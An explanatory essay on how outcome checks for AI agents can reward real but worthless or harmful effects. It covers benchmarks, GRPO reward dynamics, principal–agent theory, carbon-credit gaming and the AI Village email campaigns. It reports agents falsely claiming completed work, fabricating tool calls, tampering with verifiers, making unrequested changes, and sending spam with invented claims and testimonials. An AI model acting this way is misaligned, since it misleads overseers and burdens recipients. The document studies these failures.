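# Real but worthless side effects of verifying AI agents' outcomes

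## What outcome checks establish about an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software. It can send an email, change a hotel booking or open a support ticket, and it may take dozens of such steps before it stops. Programmers call the functions it can use "tools". Some tools only read data, such as one that looks up a reservation, while others make changes that remain after the run ends. Below, "effect" means any such lasting change.

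When an agent stops, it normally sends a closing message to the requester, the person or organisation that gave it the task. Outcome verification means checking the state of the world after the agent has acted, instead of trusting that message. In an example from Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The verifier is whatever decides whether a run succeeded. It can be a program that queries the records, a person, or a model judge, which is a second language model that usually works from a rubric (a list of scored criteria).

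Outcome checks are good at establishing that something happened, but less good at establishing that nothing else did. Most cannot detect whether anyone wanted the result. An agent can therefore pass by producing a real email, ticket or record that is worthless or harmful to the people it affects.

### Why operators stopped relying on reports

Outcome checks address an older problem, which is that an agent can report work it hasn't done. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, which describes a test system for business agents, opens with a traveller who wants a quiet room. The agent asks for the booking reference, looks up the reservation and replies that it has added the request. But the special-requests field is still empty, and the traveller finds out at check-in.

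Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this false success and measures how common it is, partly with data from tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which agents handle airline, retail and telecom requests from a simulated customer while a program compares the final state with the correct one. Among failed runs, the closing message falsely claimed completion 45–48% of the time in the airline and retail tasks, and 3% of the time in telecom. The telecom customer can check the state independently, which may explain the gap, but Advani leaves this as a hypothesis because it rests on one domain of this type and 15 cases. Because most runs succeeded, the 616 false claims make up about 6% of all 9,876 runs.

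Advani tested whether another model could catch false successes by reading the transcript, the full record of messages and tool calls. Across five judge models and several prompts, the best combination scored 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of false successes from true ones. The judges treated confident closing language as evidence of completion, and giving them the full task specification did not help. The transcripts contained the evidence the judges needed, but they failed to use it. These were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

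Newer agents still misreport their work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, sets of files to review. They counted a file as opened if a single line unique to it reached the model. Even so, 67.9% of runs left at least one file wholly unread. Of those incomplete reviews, 52.8% explicitly claimed to be complete and another 27.5% did not mention the gap. Runs that made false claims missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, against 32.4% for runs that opened every file. These rates will not carry over to all agent work, because the team designed the tasks to demand thoroughness after simpler ones failed to bring out the behaviour reliably. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that training rewards the appearance of completion, which takes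 less effort than doing the work when a task is hard or tedious.

Agents' reports can also be wrong outside benchmarks. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran agents with real email accounts in a live laboratory for two weeks in February 2026. In some cases, an agent reported deleting confidential information that remained accessible.

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) uses the scoring rule "The agent's account is never evidence." It scored only the difference between the database before and after each trial, and the researchers injected known damage beforehand to confirm that the comparison would detect it. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), another benchmark, ran the same tasks in two versions, one where the agent had to change real tool data and one where it only described the changes in text. Both models compared scored higher on the descriptions.

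### The requested change and everything else

Suppose an office manager tells an agent to open one ticket with the IT desk, at normal priority, about the broken printer on the third floor. The requested change is one new ticket with those contents. In program specifications, this is called the postcondition.

A postcondition describes what must be true after a task and leaves everything else open. Software researchers encountered this problem long before language models. In *"And Nothing Else Changes"*, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter traced many clumsy specifications to the lack of a way to say that a procedure changes only what the specification names. A frame condition fills this gap by requiring that everything the task did not ask to change stays as it was.

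Let *D* be the set of all differences between the records before and after the run, and let *R* be the requested change. An existence check tests whether *D* contains *R*, for example whether there is a new ticket about the third-floor printer. A full comparison of states tests whether *D* equals *R*, ignoring harmless fields such as automatic timestamps. Anything in *D* but not in *R* is an unrequested change, including an extra copy of the right ticket.

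In *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) built a benchmark on the full comparison, using replicas of office services such as Slack and the issue tracker Linear. For each task they list the expected changes: the type of record, whether the agent should add, delete or update it, the values its fields should hold, and how many such changes there should be. A run fails if it leaves behind any change that is not on the list. Because the list includes the number of changes, a run also fails if it creates a second, identical ticket when only one was expected.

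*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of the benchmark that Advani used, gives a run 1 if the final database is identical to the single correct one and the agent has told the customer everything required, and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. A false positive, a run that the verifier passes although its outcome was wrong, therefore raises the score as much as a run with a correct outcome does.

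The same number can also serve as a reward, the score that reinforcement learning trains a model to raise. The training method in *TRACE* (2026) computes its reward by comparing the final database with the correct one and checking the result that the agent communicates. *Agent World Model* (2026) also describes reward functions that inspect the database before and after the agent acts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that interviewed people in the field, lists enterprise workflows such as navigating Salesforce and filing reports as a major growth area for this training. A false positive in training inflates the model's score and also makes whatever the agent did in that run more likely next time.

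Yao and colleagues called a score of 1 perhaps necessary but not sufficient for success, because an agent might issue a product return that the customer had never confirmed, and the database would look the same. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) later examined passing τ-bench runs by three models and concluded that 27–78% of them contained a hidden violation, such as a broken rule or a policy misstated to the customer. A model judge, GPT-5, made most of those judgments, so the exact percentages deserve some caution after Advani's results. The gap is still real, because an end state does not record how the agent reached it.

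### Four ways to finish the ticket task

The printer ticket can go wrong in four ways that matter for the design of a check.

In case 1, the agent reports a ticket number but opens no ticket. In case 2, it opens a ticket about the printer on the second floor. In case 3, it opens the right ticket, then a duplicate, and emails everyone on the floor about the fault. In case 4, it opens the ticket the manager specified, but a technician replaced the printer that morning, so nobody needs the ticket.

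| Case | Report check (read the closing message) | Existence check (look for the ticket) | Full comparison of states | Judgement of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claims a ticket, opens none | No | Yes | Yes | Only if the judge consults the records |
| 2. Opens a wrong ticket | Rarely | Only if the check names the field that is wrong | Yes | Usually |
| 3. Opens the right ticket plus extras | Only if the agent mentions them | No | Yes | Only if the judge sees the extras |
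| 4. Opens the specified ticket, which nobody needs | No | No | No | Yes, if the judge knows what people need |

Case 2 shows that the result of an existence check depends on what its author chose to check. The ticket for the second-floor printer passes a check for any new ticket but fails one that also reads the location. In Microsoft's tests, 12.1% of failed runs, averaged across models, contained a similar mistake, in which a write went through but touched the wrong record, set a wrong value or otherwise changed the wrong thing.

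*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) provides evidence for case 3. It tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the trap is a linked internal ticket that the agent might also comment on without being asked. In 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal, the agent also made a change the user had not authorised. That figure includes deliberately ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question and any write counted against it. The share was 4.1% on the unambiguous tasks, which is the fairer estimate of how often an agent that does what the user asked also makes an unauthorised change.

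A goal check can miss nearly all of this damage. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) compared the whole state of the records after each run and found 20 runs of one task in which the agent had done damage. In 18 of them, the agent had left the status field alone and edited something else, such as the description or the closing notes. The test environment's verifier read only the fields named in the goal and passed all 18.

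In Case 4, by contrast, *D* equals *R* exactly, so a stricter comparison would find no fault. The agent has met the specification, but the specification no longer matches anyone's need. To catch the fault, a verifier would need to know that the printer works, which neither snapshot of the ticket system shows. The manager, the technician, or a model judge given this information may have it.

An outcome check can also fail valuable work. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy during a flight-booking task in tau2-bench. The resulting solution was better for the customer but failed the test as written.

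### Fabricated evidence and tampering

Two other failures also produce a pass that the agent has not earned, and they call for different defences.

An agent fabricates evidence when it makes it look as though an effect occurred when it did not, for example by inventing a ticket number or writing a false log entry. Smyth and colleagues cite an extreme case from an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI agents broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a test. Some of the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of fake tool calls. The defence is to check for the effect in a source that the agent cannot write to.

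An agent tampers with the verifier when it edits the test, replaces the expected answer or switches off the monitor. Isolating the verifier from the agent helps prevent this. In ThinkingBox, the agent can reach the records only through its permitted tools, and the evaluator collects the final state through separate calls that the agent never sees.

Neither defence works against a worthless effect. The unneeded printer ticket is in the database, the evidence for it is true, and the verifier works as its designer intended. A borderline case is an agent that marks a ticket "solved" while the printer still jams. The record is false, but the edit really happened and a state check will pass it, so it belongs with worthless effects.

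### Worthless to whom

Whether an effect has value depends on whom you ask. The office manager in case 4 might still want the ticket, perhaps to document the fault for a warranty claim. The technician is a recipient, someone who has to read, sort or act on what the agent produced, and wastes a few minutes on the ticket. A third party, such as a colleague whose own printer has just failed, waits a little longer for help. A verifier that consults only the requester will count the ticket as useful.

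The interests can diverge much further. Shapira and colleagues distinguish an agent's owner, who controls it, from non-owners, who only talk to it. In one of their cases, a non-owner pressed an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it proposed resetting the whole account. The non-owner approved, and approved again when the agent checked. The agent then reset the account and lost access to its mail. The non-owner had agreed to every step, but the reset harmed the owner.

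An unrequested change can still be useful. The rule in *Task Success Is Not Enough* tests whether the user authorised a change, not whether the change did harm. In one of its traps, the user asks the agent to move a review meeting to 11 o'clock, and the guest list includes outside partners. An agent that sends the partners new invitations breaks the rule, even though they may well be glad to know the new time.

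## Why a check for real effects can reward worthless ones

A verifier's score can depend only on what the verifier reads. Suppose an agent does the printer task twice, and in only one run asks the technician whether the printer is still broken before opening the ticket. Both runs leave the same record and pass a check that the ticket exists, so training on the result does not favour the run in which the agent asked.

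In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts the same task several times. Each run's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes that run's steps more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely. When every run in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. For example, *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) describes tests that would give full reward whether a payment request was sent once or twice, so training on them would neither discourage the duplicate nor encourage it.

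### When the reward is a count

A count target, such as "open as many tickets as you can", not only ignores whether tickets are useful but also rewards opening more of them. Suppose an agent has 60 minutes and can either open a useless ticket in 2 minutes or spend 20 minutes tracking down a real fault and opening a useful one. A useful ticket adds 10 units of value for the organisation, and the IT desk's work to sort each ticket, useful or not, subtracts 1.

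| Useful tickets | Useless tickets | Verified count | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 30 − 3 = +27 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 20 − 12 = +8 |
| 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 − 21 = −11 |
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 − 30 = −30 |

Each useful ticket that the agent gives up raises the count by 9 and lowers the net value by 19. The ranking does not depend on the sorting cost. If sorting were free, the first row would be worth 30 and the last row 0, and the last row would still have the highest count.

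Suppose GRPO trains a model on this count, and six of eight runs open 3 useful tickets each while the other two open 30 useless ones each. The average reward is 9.75. The two runs that open useless tickets each get an advantage of about +1.73, and the other six each get about −0.58. Training therefore makes the model more likely to open many useless tickets, even though most of its runs initially opened useful ones.

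Even if a designer gives a large reward for each repaired printer and only a small bonus for each ticket, as a step towards a repair, the agent may still pursue tickets instead of repairs. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the final goal earns a large reward *M*, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn anything again. If the reward function also gives *M*/20 for every step spent at an intermediate goal, the policy with the highest average reward stays there forever. This result depends on the long wait, because an agent that could return to the final goal quickly would have less to gain by stopping halfway.

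### Two formal results

Economists studied the same problem in employment contracts. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. With two tasks, the employee puts effort *t*₁ into one the employer can measure and *t*₂ into one the employer can't. The employer's benefit is *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂), the employee's private cost is *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂), and the employer pays a bonus for each unit of measured output.

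The employee raises *t*₁ until the cost of a little more effort equals the bonus. Nobody pays for *t*₂, so the employee stops where a little more of it would start to cost something. If the tasks compete for time or attention, extra work on the first makes work on the second more costly, and *t*₂ falls. Writing subscripts for derivatives, it falls by *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ for each extra unit of *t*₁. The employer's gain from that extra unit is therefore

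*B*₁ − *B*₂ · *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂.

The first term is the value of the additional measured work, and the second is the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. When the second term is larger, any positive bonus does harm. The model assumes that pay rises linearly with measured output, that measurement error is normally distributed, and that the employee's dislike of risk does not change with wealth.

In the ticket example, opening tickets is the measured task and finding out whether anyone needs them is the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider the extreme case where the measured work is worthless without the unmeasured work. In that case, if the employee will do some work without a bonus, the best contract is a fixed wage. This can hold even when output is measured accurately, so counting tickets more reliably would not justify the bonus.

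A fixed wage has no useful counterpart in GRPO, because giving every run the same reward leaves the model's behavior unchanged. To improve the model, a designer has to find a reward that provides some information about the unmeasured task.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to the things a goal leaves out. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. A machine maximizes a proxy, which is a goal that includes only some of these attributes.

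Their first theorem is that if the machine settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above that level, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then rise, so the state could not have been final.

This alone does not make the outcome bad, because the floor might be tolerable. The second theorem gives conditions that do make it bad. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. Optimising any incomplete proxy then eventually takes the person's overall utility below a chosen level. How low the floor must be depends on that level.

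Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and overall utility is the sum of the four. Because attention is limited, the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The best balance sets each value to 5, for an overall utility of 20. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, and no value can fall below zero, the system drives diversity and well-being to zero and raises the other two to about 7.1 each. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while overall utility falls from 20 to 14.1. From a less balanced start, overall utility can rise at first and fall only later, so early results can make a bad proxy look good.

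For tickets, the omitted attribute is the IT desk's time. This time has a floor, since technicians can't lose more hours than they have. The first theorem therefore applies more naturally than the second, and it implies that an agent pushed hard enough to raise the ticket count would use up all the time the desk has for sorting tickets.

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study is for the machine to leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was. A suitable proxy then rises only when the person's utility does. This mathematical form of a frame condition does not fully solve the ticket problem, because even a useful ticket takes a technician's time. Another remedy is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees improvement only if the machine does not waste resources or change the world too much between revisions.

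Both results are related to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. People usually quote it in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The ticket count stays accurate but stops indicating how much useful work the agent has done.

### Carbon credits and bank accounts

Carbon markets provide a human example of paying for an effect that really happened. HCFC-22 is a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics such as Teflon. Factories that make it also produce a waste gas, HFC-23, which the Kyoto Protocol's accounting rules treated as 11,700 times as potent as carbon dioxide. A plant that burned a tonne of HFC-23 instead of releasing it could therefore earn about 11,700 credits. A buyer could use each credit to cover a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted elsewhere.

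In *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?*, Michael Wara (2007) estimated that HFC-23 credits would bring in about €4.7 billion, while capturing and destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. The credits made the waste gas valuable, and plants could influence how much of it they made through how much HCFC-22 they produced and how they ran the process.

Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse Effects of Carbon Markets on HFC-23 and SF6 Abatement Projects in Russia*, examined how plants used that freedom. The Russian projects destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆), another potent industrial gas. They found that all the projects raised their generation of waste gas to unprecedented levels once the extra gas could earn extra credits. The timing is the strongest evidence, because the same plants had generated less waste gas before.

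If a plant makes an extra tonne of HFC-23 and then burns it, the atmosphere ends up roughly as it would have been if the plant had never made the gas. But the credits for burning it let buyers emit another 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so there is more warming overall. An inspector who measured the gas entering the incinerator would still find the record accurate. The payment was based on the false assumption that the plant would have produced and released this gas anyway.

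The Kyoto scheme for developing countries tried to protect that assumption by capping the waste gas eligible for credits, based on a plant's past production and waste rate. Such a cap needs records from before the payments began. Before giving an agent a count target, an organisation can likewise record how many tickets people normally open and how many lead to a repair.

The US bank Wells Fargo is a less clear example. It set its staff demanding sales targets, and employees met them partly by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, fined the bank $100 million. The bank's own analysis had identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit-card applications that customers may not have authorised. The accounts existed in the bank's systems and counted towards the targets, and some customers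 paid fees on them. But some employees also invented email addresses to enrol customers in online services. Because the case mixes worthless effects with fabricated evidence, the HFC-23 plants are a better match for an agent that passes a check without faking evidence.

### How far the comparison with people holds

A plant manager can read the rules, work out that waste gas has become profitable and change the process on purpose. A model trained with GRPO needs no such plan, but training can strengthen only what it already does some of the time. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show this in *Rate or Fate?* with a mathematical model of the training, in which a kind of answer that starts at zero probability stays there. The human cases may therefore overstate how readily training produces elaborate schemes. They are a better guide to simple behaviour that a model is likely to produce by accident,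 such as opening a ticket without checking whether anyone needs it.

Employees and software agents also face different limits on effort. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, harm arises because the employee has to neglect one task to do more of the other. A software agent may have enough time for both. If it opens 3 useful tickets and 30 useless ones, the count is 33 and the net value is 30 − 33 = −3. The agent has neglected nothing, and the loss falls entirely on the people who sort the tickets. Employees also have reasons outside the pay scheme to hold back, such as fear of prosecution. A model's restraint, if it has any, comes from its earlier training and its instructions, and further training on a bad reward can weaken it.

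There is some direct evidence that trained models can find the kind of loophole the HFC-23 plants used. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) gave models simulated regulations and tested whether they found strategies that satisfy a rule's wording but defeat its purpose. On regulations drawn from history, reinforcement learning recovered 61% of the exploits, against 43–54% for three search methods that don't use it. It had no such lead on two sets of invented regulations. The experiment shows what models can find when researchers optimise them to find loopholes, but not how often ordinary training on office tasks would lead models to exploit them.

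### Learning from a faulty verifier

A verifier that passes worthless work produces false positives, and researchers have studied what these do to training, mostly on mathematics and code. Rad and colleagues start with random errors. Let *TPR* be the share of good runs that the verifier passes and *FPR* the share of bad runs that it passes, and define *J* = *TPR* − *FPR*. If *p* is the proportion of bad runs the model produces, their model of GRPO gives

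d*p*/d*t* = −*η* · (*J*/*σ*) · *p*²(1 − *p*)²,

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right apart from *J* is positive, or zero at the extremes, so the sign of *J* decides the direction. If *J* is above zero, bad runs die out, and a noisier verifier only makes this slower. If *J* is below zero, bad runs take over. A verifier that passes 90% of good runs and 60% of bad ones has *J* = 0.3 and still teaches the right lesson. The researchers confirmed the change of direction at zero by training a model to write Python with artificial noise in the rewards.

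The formula can be applied to whether a ticket is wanted. An existence check passes every real ticket, wanted or not, so *TPR* and *FPR* are both 1, *J* is 0, and training gets no signal. When the target is a number of tickets, useless runs score higher than useful ones, which has the same effect as a negative *J*.

Even the neutral case may be harmful. Rad and colleagues also find that when several kinds of answer are correct, training converges on the one that was most likely at the start. GRPO uses only the reward, so the same should apply when one way of passing is useful and another is worthless. If the model more often opens a ticket without checking, training could make it do so almost every time while it is still learning to pass. Nobody appears to have tested this on agents.

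Experiments broadly support the claim that training tolerates random errors, within limits. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier error. In one study, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with clean rewards. Another model collapsed when 30% were flipped. Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that more training will eventually close the gap, but *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that it persisted in small models even with far more runs per question.

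An existence check that passes a worthless ticket makes a systematic error, not a random one, because it would pass the same ticket every time. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied systematic errors. They trained two models on sums with decimal numbers, where a program can determine the right answer, and deliberately built faults into that program.

Systematically rejecting correct answers did little lasting damage. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving. Accepting wrong answers was worse. In one version, the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the correct one. By about step 50 it was passing nearly every wrong answer the model gave, so almost all runs earned the same reward and progress stalled. In another version, the verifier accepted any answer that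 contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with a sound verifier, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python".

The two words differed in the behaviour that came with them. Models that learned to begin with "Certainly" mostly went on to do the sum properly, while models rewarded for "python" began to write code and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measured this by comparing how answers containing the word and the model's other answers score under a perfect verifier. Training tended to collapse when a phrase was common at the start and went with worse answers, and to stall at a mediocre level when the phrase went with better ones.

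The verifier's error rate at the start did not predict the outcome. When the researchers narrowed the accepted range so that it included wrong answers on only one side of the correct one, the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but training ended worse. Using a perfect verifier on one step in ten prevented most of the damage in the runs that would have stalled, but preventing collapse took one step in two. Even then, the models in most cases kept producing the rewarded pattern alongside correct reasoning.

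The task was simple and the researchers planted the errors, so these results show what can happen, not how often it does. The effect was milder with a real verifier. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 programming tasks and varied only the tests that supplied the reward, using either the original tests, about three per task, or roughly a hundred automatically generated tests per task. The weaker original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new tasks, the models trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower than the others, and Zhang could rule out a gap of more than 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

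Harmless technicalities do not explain this result, because close to half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs. The share of false positives started at its long-run level and did not grow over 400 training steps, and the untrained model produced the same wrong programs. Zhang concludes that training was probably selecting mistakes the model already made, with no sign that the model was learning to exploit the tests. The experiment used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about larger models or longer training.

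Gupta and Joshi reconcile such findings by asking whether the model can find an error in the check and reproduce it at will. A word that always earns a pass teaches the model a trick it can reuse on the next task, while a program that happens to pass three weak tests on one task does not. Worthless tickets are closer to the word, because opening a ticket without investigating works on every ticket task and takes less effort than investigating first. This is a reason to expect more trouble from existence checks than Zhang found with weak code tests, though it is an inference from arithmetic and code tasks.

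There is little evidence from agents that act on records. Gupta and Joshi, whose search ended in September 2026, found no training studies on this. Abrich cites a later training study, on artificial agent tasks, in which making half of the verifiers too permissive cut the model's true ability by 7 points. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that in its own training runs, an agent learned to get past a model judge by putting junk code into its write calls.

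*Learning What to Change* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed agent study, changes the reward in the other direction. The paper uses a tutoring agent that keeps files and learning records for each student. In a typical failure, a student asked for an explanation of conditional probability. The agent wrote a good handout, then logged a learning event that updated the student's profile, although the student had not submitted any work. Before the new training, a judge of teaching quality passed 169 of 180 trials, but 84 of the 180 contained an unwanted side effect.

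The researchers then trained the model with a reward that fell to zero after any serious unrequested change. Otherwise, the reward combined the requested effects, the order of the steps and the quality of the teaching. Side-effect failures dropped from 84 to 18, and teaching quality stayed the same. The researchers did not test the parts of the reward separately, so the penalty may not account for the whole improvement. The model may also have become a little too cautious. On two kinds of task where the student asked for a change to a profile or a reminder, it passed 4 of 6 trials of each, down from all 6. The study shows that a model can learn restraint from a reward that covers side effects, but the researchers had to specify in advance which changes each task allowed.

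### Training pressure and badly stated goals

An agent can flood a help desk without any of this training. Suppose the office manager tells an ordinary agent to open at least ten tickets in the next hour. Each useful ticket takes 20 minutes, so the agent can't reach ten with useful tickets alone. The best it can do is open 2 useful tickets and 8 useless ones, which takes 56 minutes and has a net value of 20 − 10 = +10. Without the target, it could have opened 3 useful tickets, for a net value of +27. The loss comes from the manager's instruction, which the agent followed.

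A bad target in the instruction and a trained preference for volume need different remedies. Rewriting the instruction can fix a bad target the same day. If training has made the model prefer volume, the preference can carry over to tasks whose instructions contain no number, and the developer may have to correct the reward and train again. An operator can tell the two apart by running the same agent on the same tasks with the number removed and the purpose stated. If the useless tickets disappear, the instruction was the main cause. If they persist, the next step is to compare the model with its version from before the training, as in Zhang's experiment, to see whether the habit was already there or grew as the reward rose.

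The software around an agent can create similar pressure without changing the model. Some systems run an agent several times and keep the attempt with the highest score, or let it retry until the verifier passes. If the score is a count of verified effects, the system keeps the attempt with the most tickets. Zhang cites a 2026 study by Zhou of models trained against a model judge, in which choosing the best-scoring of many samples reproduced the inflated scores without any training. In a system that selects attempts by score, a new instruction may achieve little until the operator also changes the score.

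## Agents that verified their emails and sent spam

In December 2025 a group of AI agents was given a numerical target that included the recipient's approval as a requirement. The agents belonged to the AI Village, a public experiment that the non-profit Sage has run since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Google account, and the agents coordinate in a group chat. The operators set a new goal most weeks and then try not to interfere.

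### The goal

On 22 December Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, told ten agents to do random acts of kindness until the end of the week. He asked for "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness as you can" towards a variety of people, and said an act would count only if the agent got confirmation that the person appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), a page on the project's website, gives the full message.

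This is a much better target than a count of opened tickets, because an unwanted email would score nothing. But the message did not specify who would check the confirmations, and the agents ended up scoring themselves.

The agents divided the work within minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 planned to thank maintainers of open-source software, Claude Haiku 4.5 to thank people in the AI community, and Gemini 3 Pro to fix bugs on GitHub, a code-sharing site. By the end of the first day, Opus had sent 11 thank-you emails and Haiku had sent 24. These figures come from a daily summary that another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote for AI Digest. The summary may contain errors, according to a notice on the page.

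### How sending came to count as kindness

The agents had a routine they called Law M for proving that an email had been sent. It addressed a real weakness. According to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a profile also written by a model, Claude Opus 4.5 often ended a computer session one step early, for example by typing an email but not clicking Send.

The programmer Simon Willison recovered the agents' logs from the data behind the project's website. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the entries about one email that Opus sent on Christmas Day to Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go and of UTF-8, the web's standard text encoding.

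At 10:37 a.m. California time, Opus logged that it had found Pike's email address. It had added ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. The session ended before Opus could write anything else. At 10:39 it logged that it had typed the subject line, and at 10:42 the body, but both times the session ended before it could send the email. Opus correctly recorded in all three entries that the email had not gone out. In the last, it added that the Sent folder still held 58 messages and would have to reach 59.

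At 10:43 Opus declared "Act #3 COMPLETE". As evidence, it listed that it had clicked Send, that Gmail had displayed "Message sent", that the Sent folder had gone from 58 to 59, and that the email was at the top of the folder with the time 10:43. It then updated a table of the day's acts, which had columns for the recipient, address and time but not for replies, and began looking for a fourth person to thank.

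Opus accepted proof that it had sent the email in place of proof that the recipient appreciated it. It counted the act within a minute of sending the email, about four hours before Pike's screenshot of the email was taken. None of the four log entries mentions the confirmation that the goal required. Unlike the request for a printer ticket, this goal covered the recipient's view, but the agent didn't check it.

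The substitution is even clearer in another email, in which GPT-5.2 thanked the Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches research computing. The session was labelled "Send Carpentries email (Law-M)". In the subject line, the agent told the recipients that no reply was needed. If they therefore didn't reply, the act could not count under Binksmith's rule.

The summary gives a total of 118 "verified" acts by the end of 24 December and 157 a day later. The logs Willison published confirm how the acts were counted but are too few to confirm either total, and the page's headline refers to "hundreds" of emails. According to the summary, the agents received one confirmed positive response, a warm note from Laurie Blake of Caning Canada, a chair-caning business. That would make the acceptance rate, the share of effects that recipients confirm or otherwise treat as useful, about 0.6%. DeepSeek-V3.2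 also received two replies with technical feedback, one from Binksmith. Counting both as appreciation would raise the rate to 1.9%.

### The recipients' replies

Dan Abramov, a developer known for his work on the web library React, wrote that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'". He asked Opus to tell the whole village this and confirm that it had. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, replied "Stop."

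AI Digest dates both complaints to 10:10 a.m. on 25 December, which is probably a day too early. Opus didn't log its email to van Rossum until 10:28 that morning, and an agent's comment on the complaints refers to a policy the operators announced on the 26th.

Pike posted the email on the social network Bluesky with a string of obscenities, adding, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." Part of his anger was about the AI industry's spending and use of resources, so not all of it reflects the harm done by one email. But being thanked by that industry for "striving for simpler software" set it off. Rich Hickey, who created the programming language Clojure, got a similar message signed by Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Thanks AI!*, Hickey called it an expression of "an emotion unfelt" and predicted that such agents would flood the remaining channels people use to reach each other.

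The facts in the email to Pike were accurate. He helped create Go and UTF-8, and he and Brian Kernighan wrote the books it mentions. The email also said that an AI system had sent it. A verifier that checked delivery, accuracy and disclosure would have passed it.

Most recipients never answered. Some may have been mildly pleased, and others may have deleted the message unread or never seen it, so the four known complaints do not establish that most people minded. The kickoff rule scores an unconfirmed act as zero, so this uncertainty counts against the agents under that rule. It made no difference under Law M.

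### The autumn emails that mostly never arrived

The same project had produced a different kind of email failure two months earlier. In October the operators told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. The agents built a web tool that helps people find out which benefits they qualify for. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) reports that they tried to promote it on Reddit, were blocked, and emailed charities instead. In November their task was to create a popular daily puzzle game, and they promoted that by email too, sending more than 120 messages according to AI Digest.

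Shoshannah Tekofsky, who writes for the project, reviewed both campaigns. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone.

One false claim began with two separate rejections from Heifer International, the only charity that answered the emails about the benefits tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed the charity had read and reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had "validated" the tool and that they could use this as "social proof". The claim grew over dozens of emails until Claude Opus 4.1 was writing that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus's memory file contained both the rejection and the claim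 of social proof. AI Digest's summary of the campaign, which Sonnet 4.5 also wrote, repeats the claim that Heifer "had at least reviewed the screener". Tekofsky says it had not.

The emails about the game contained made-up usage figures and teacher testimonials. In one, Sonnet 4.5 told the makers of a video channel that it had followed them "for years".

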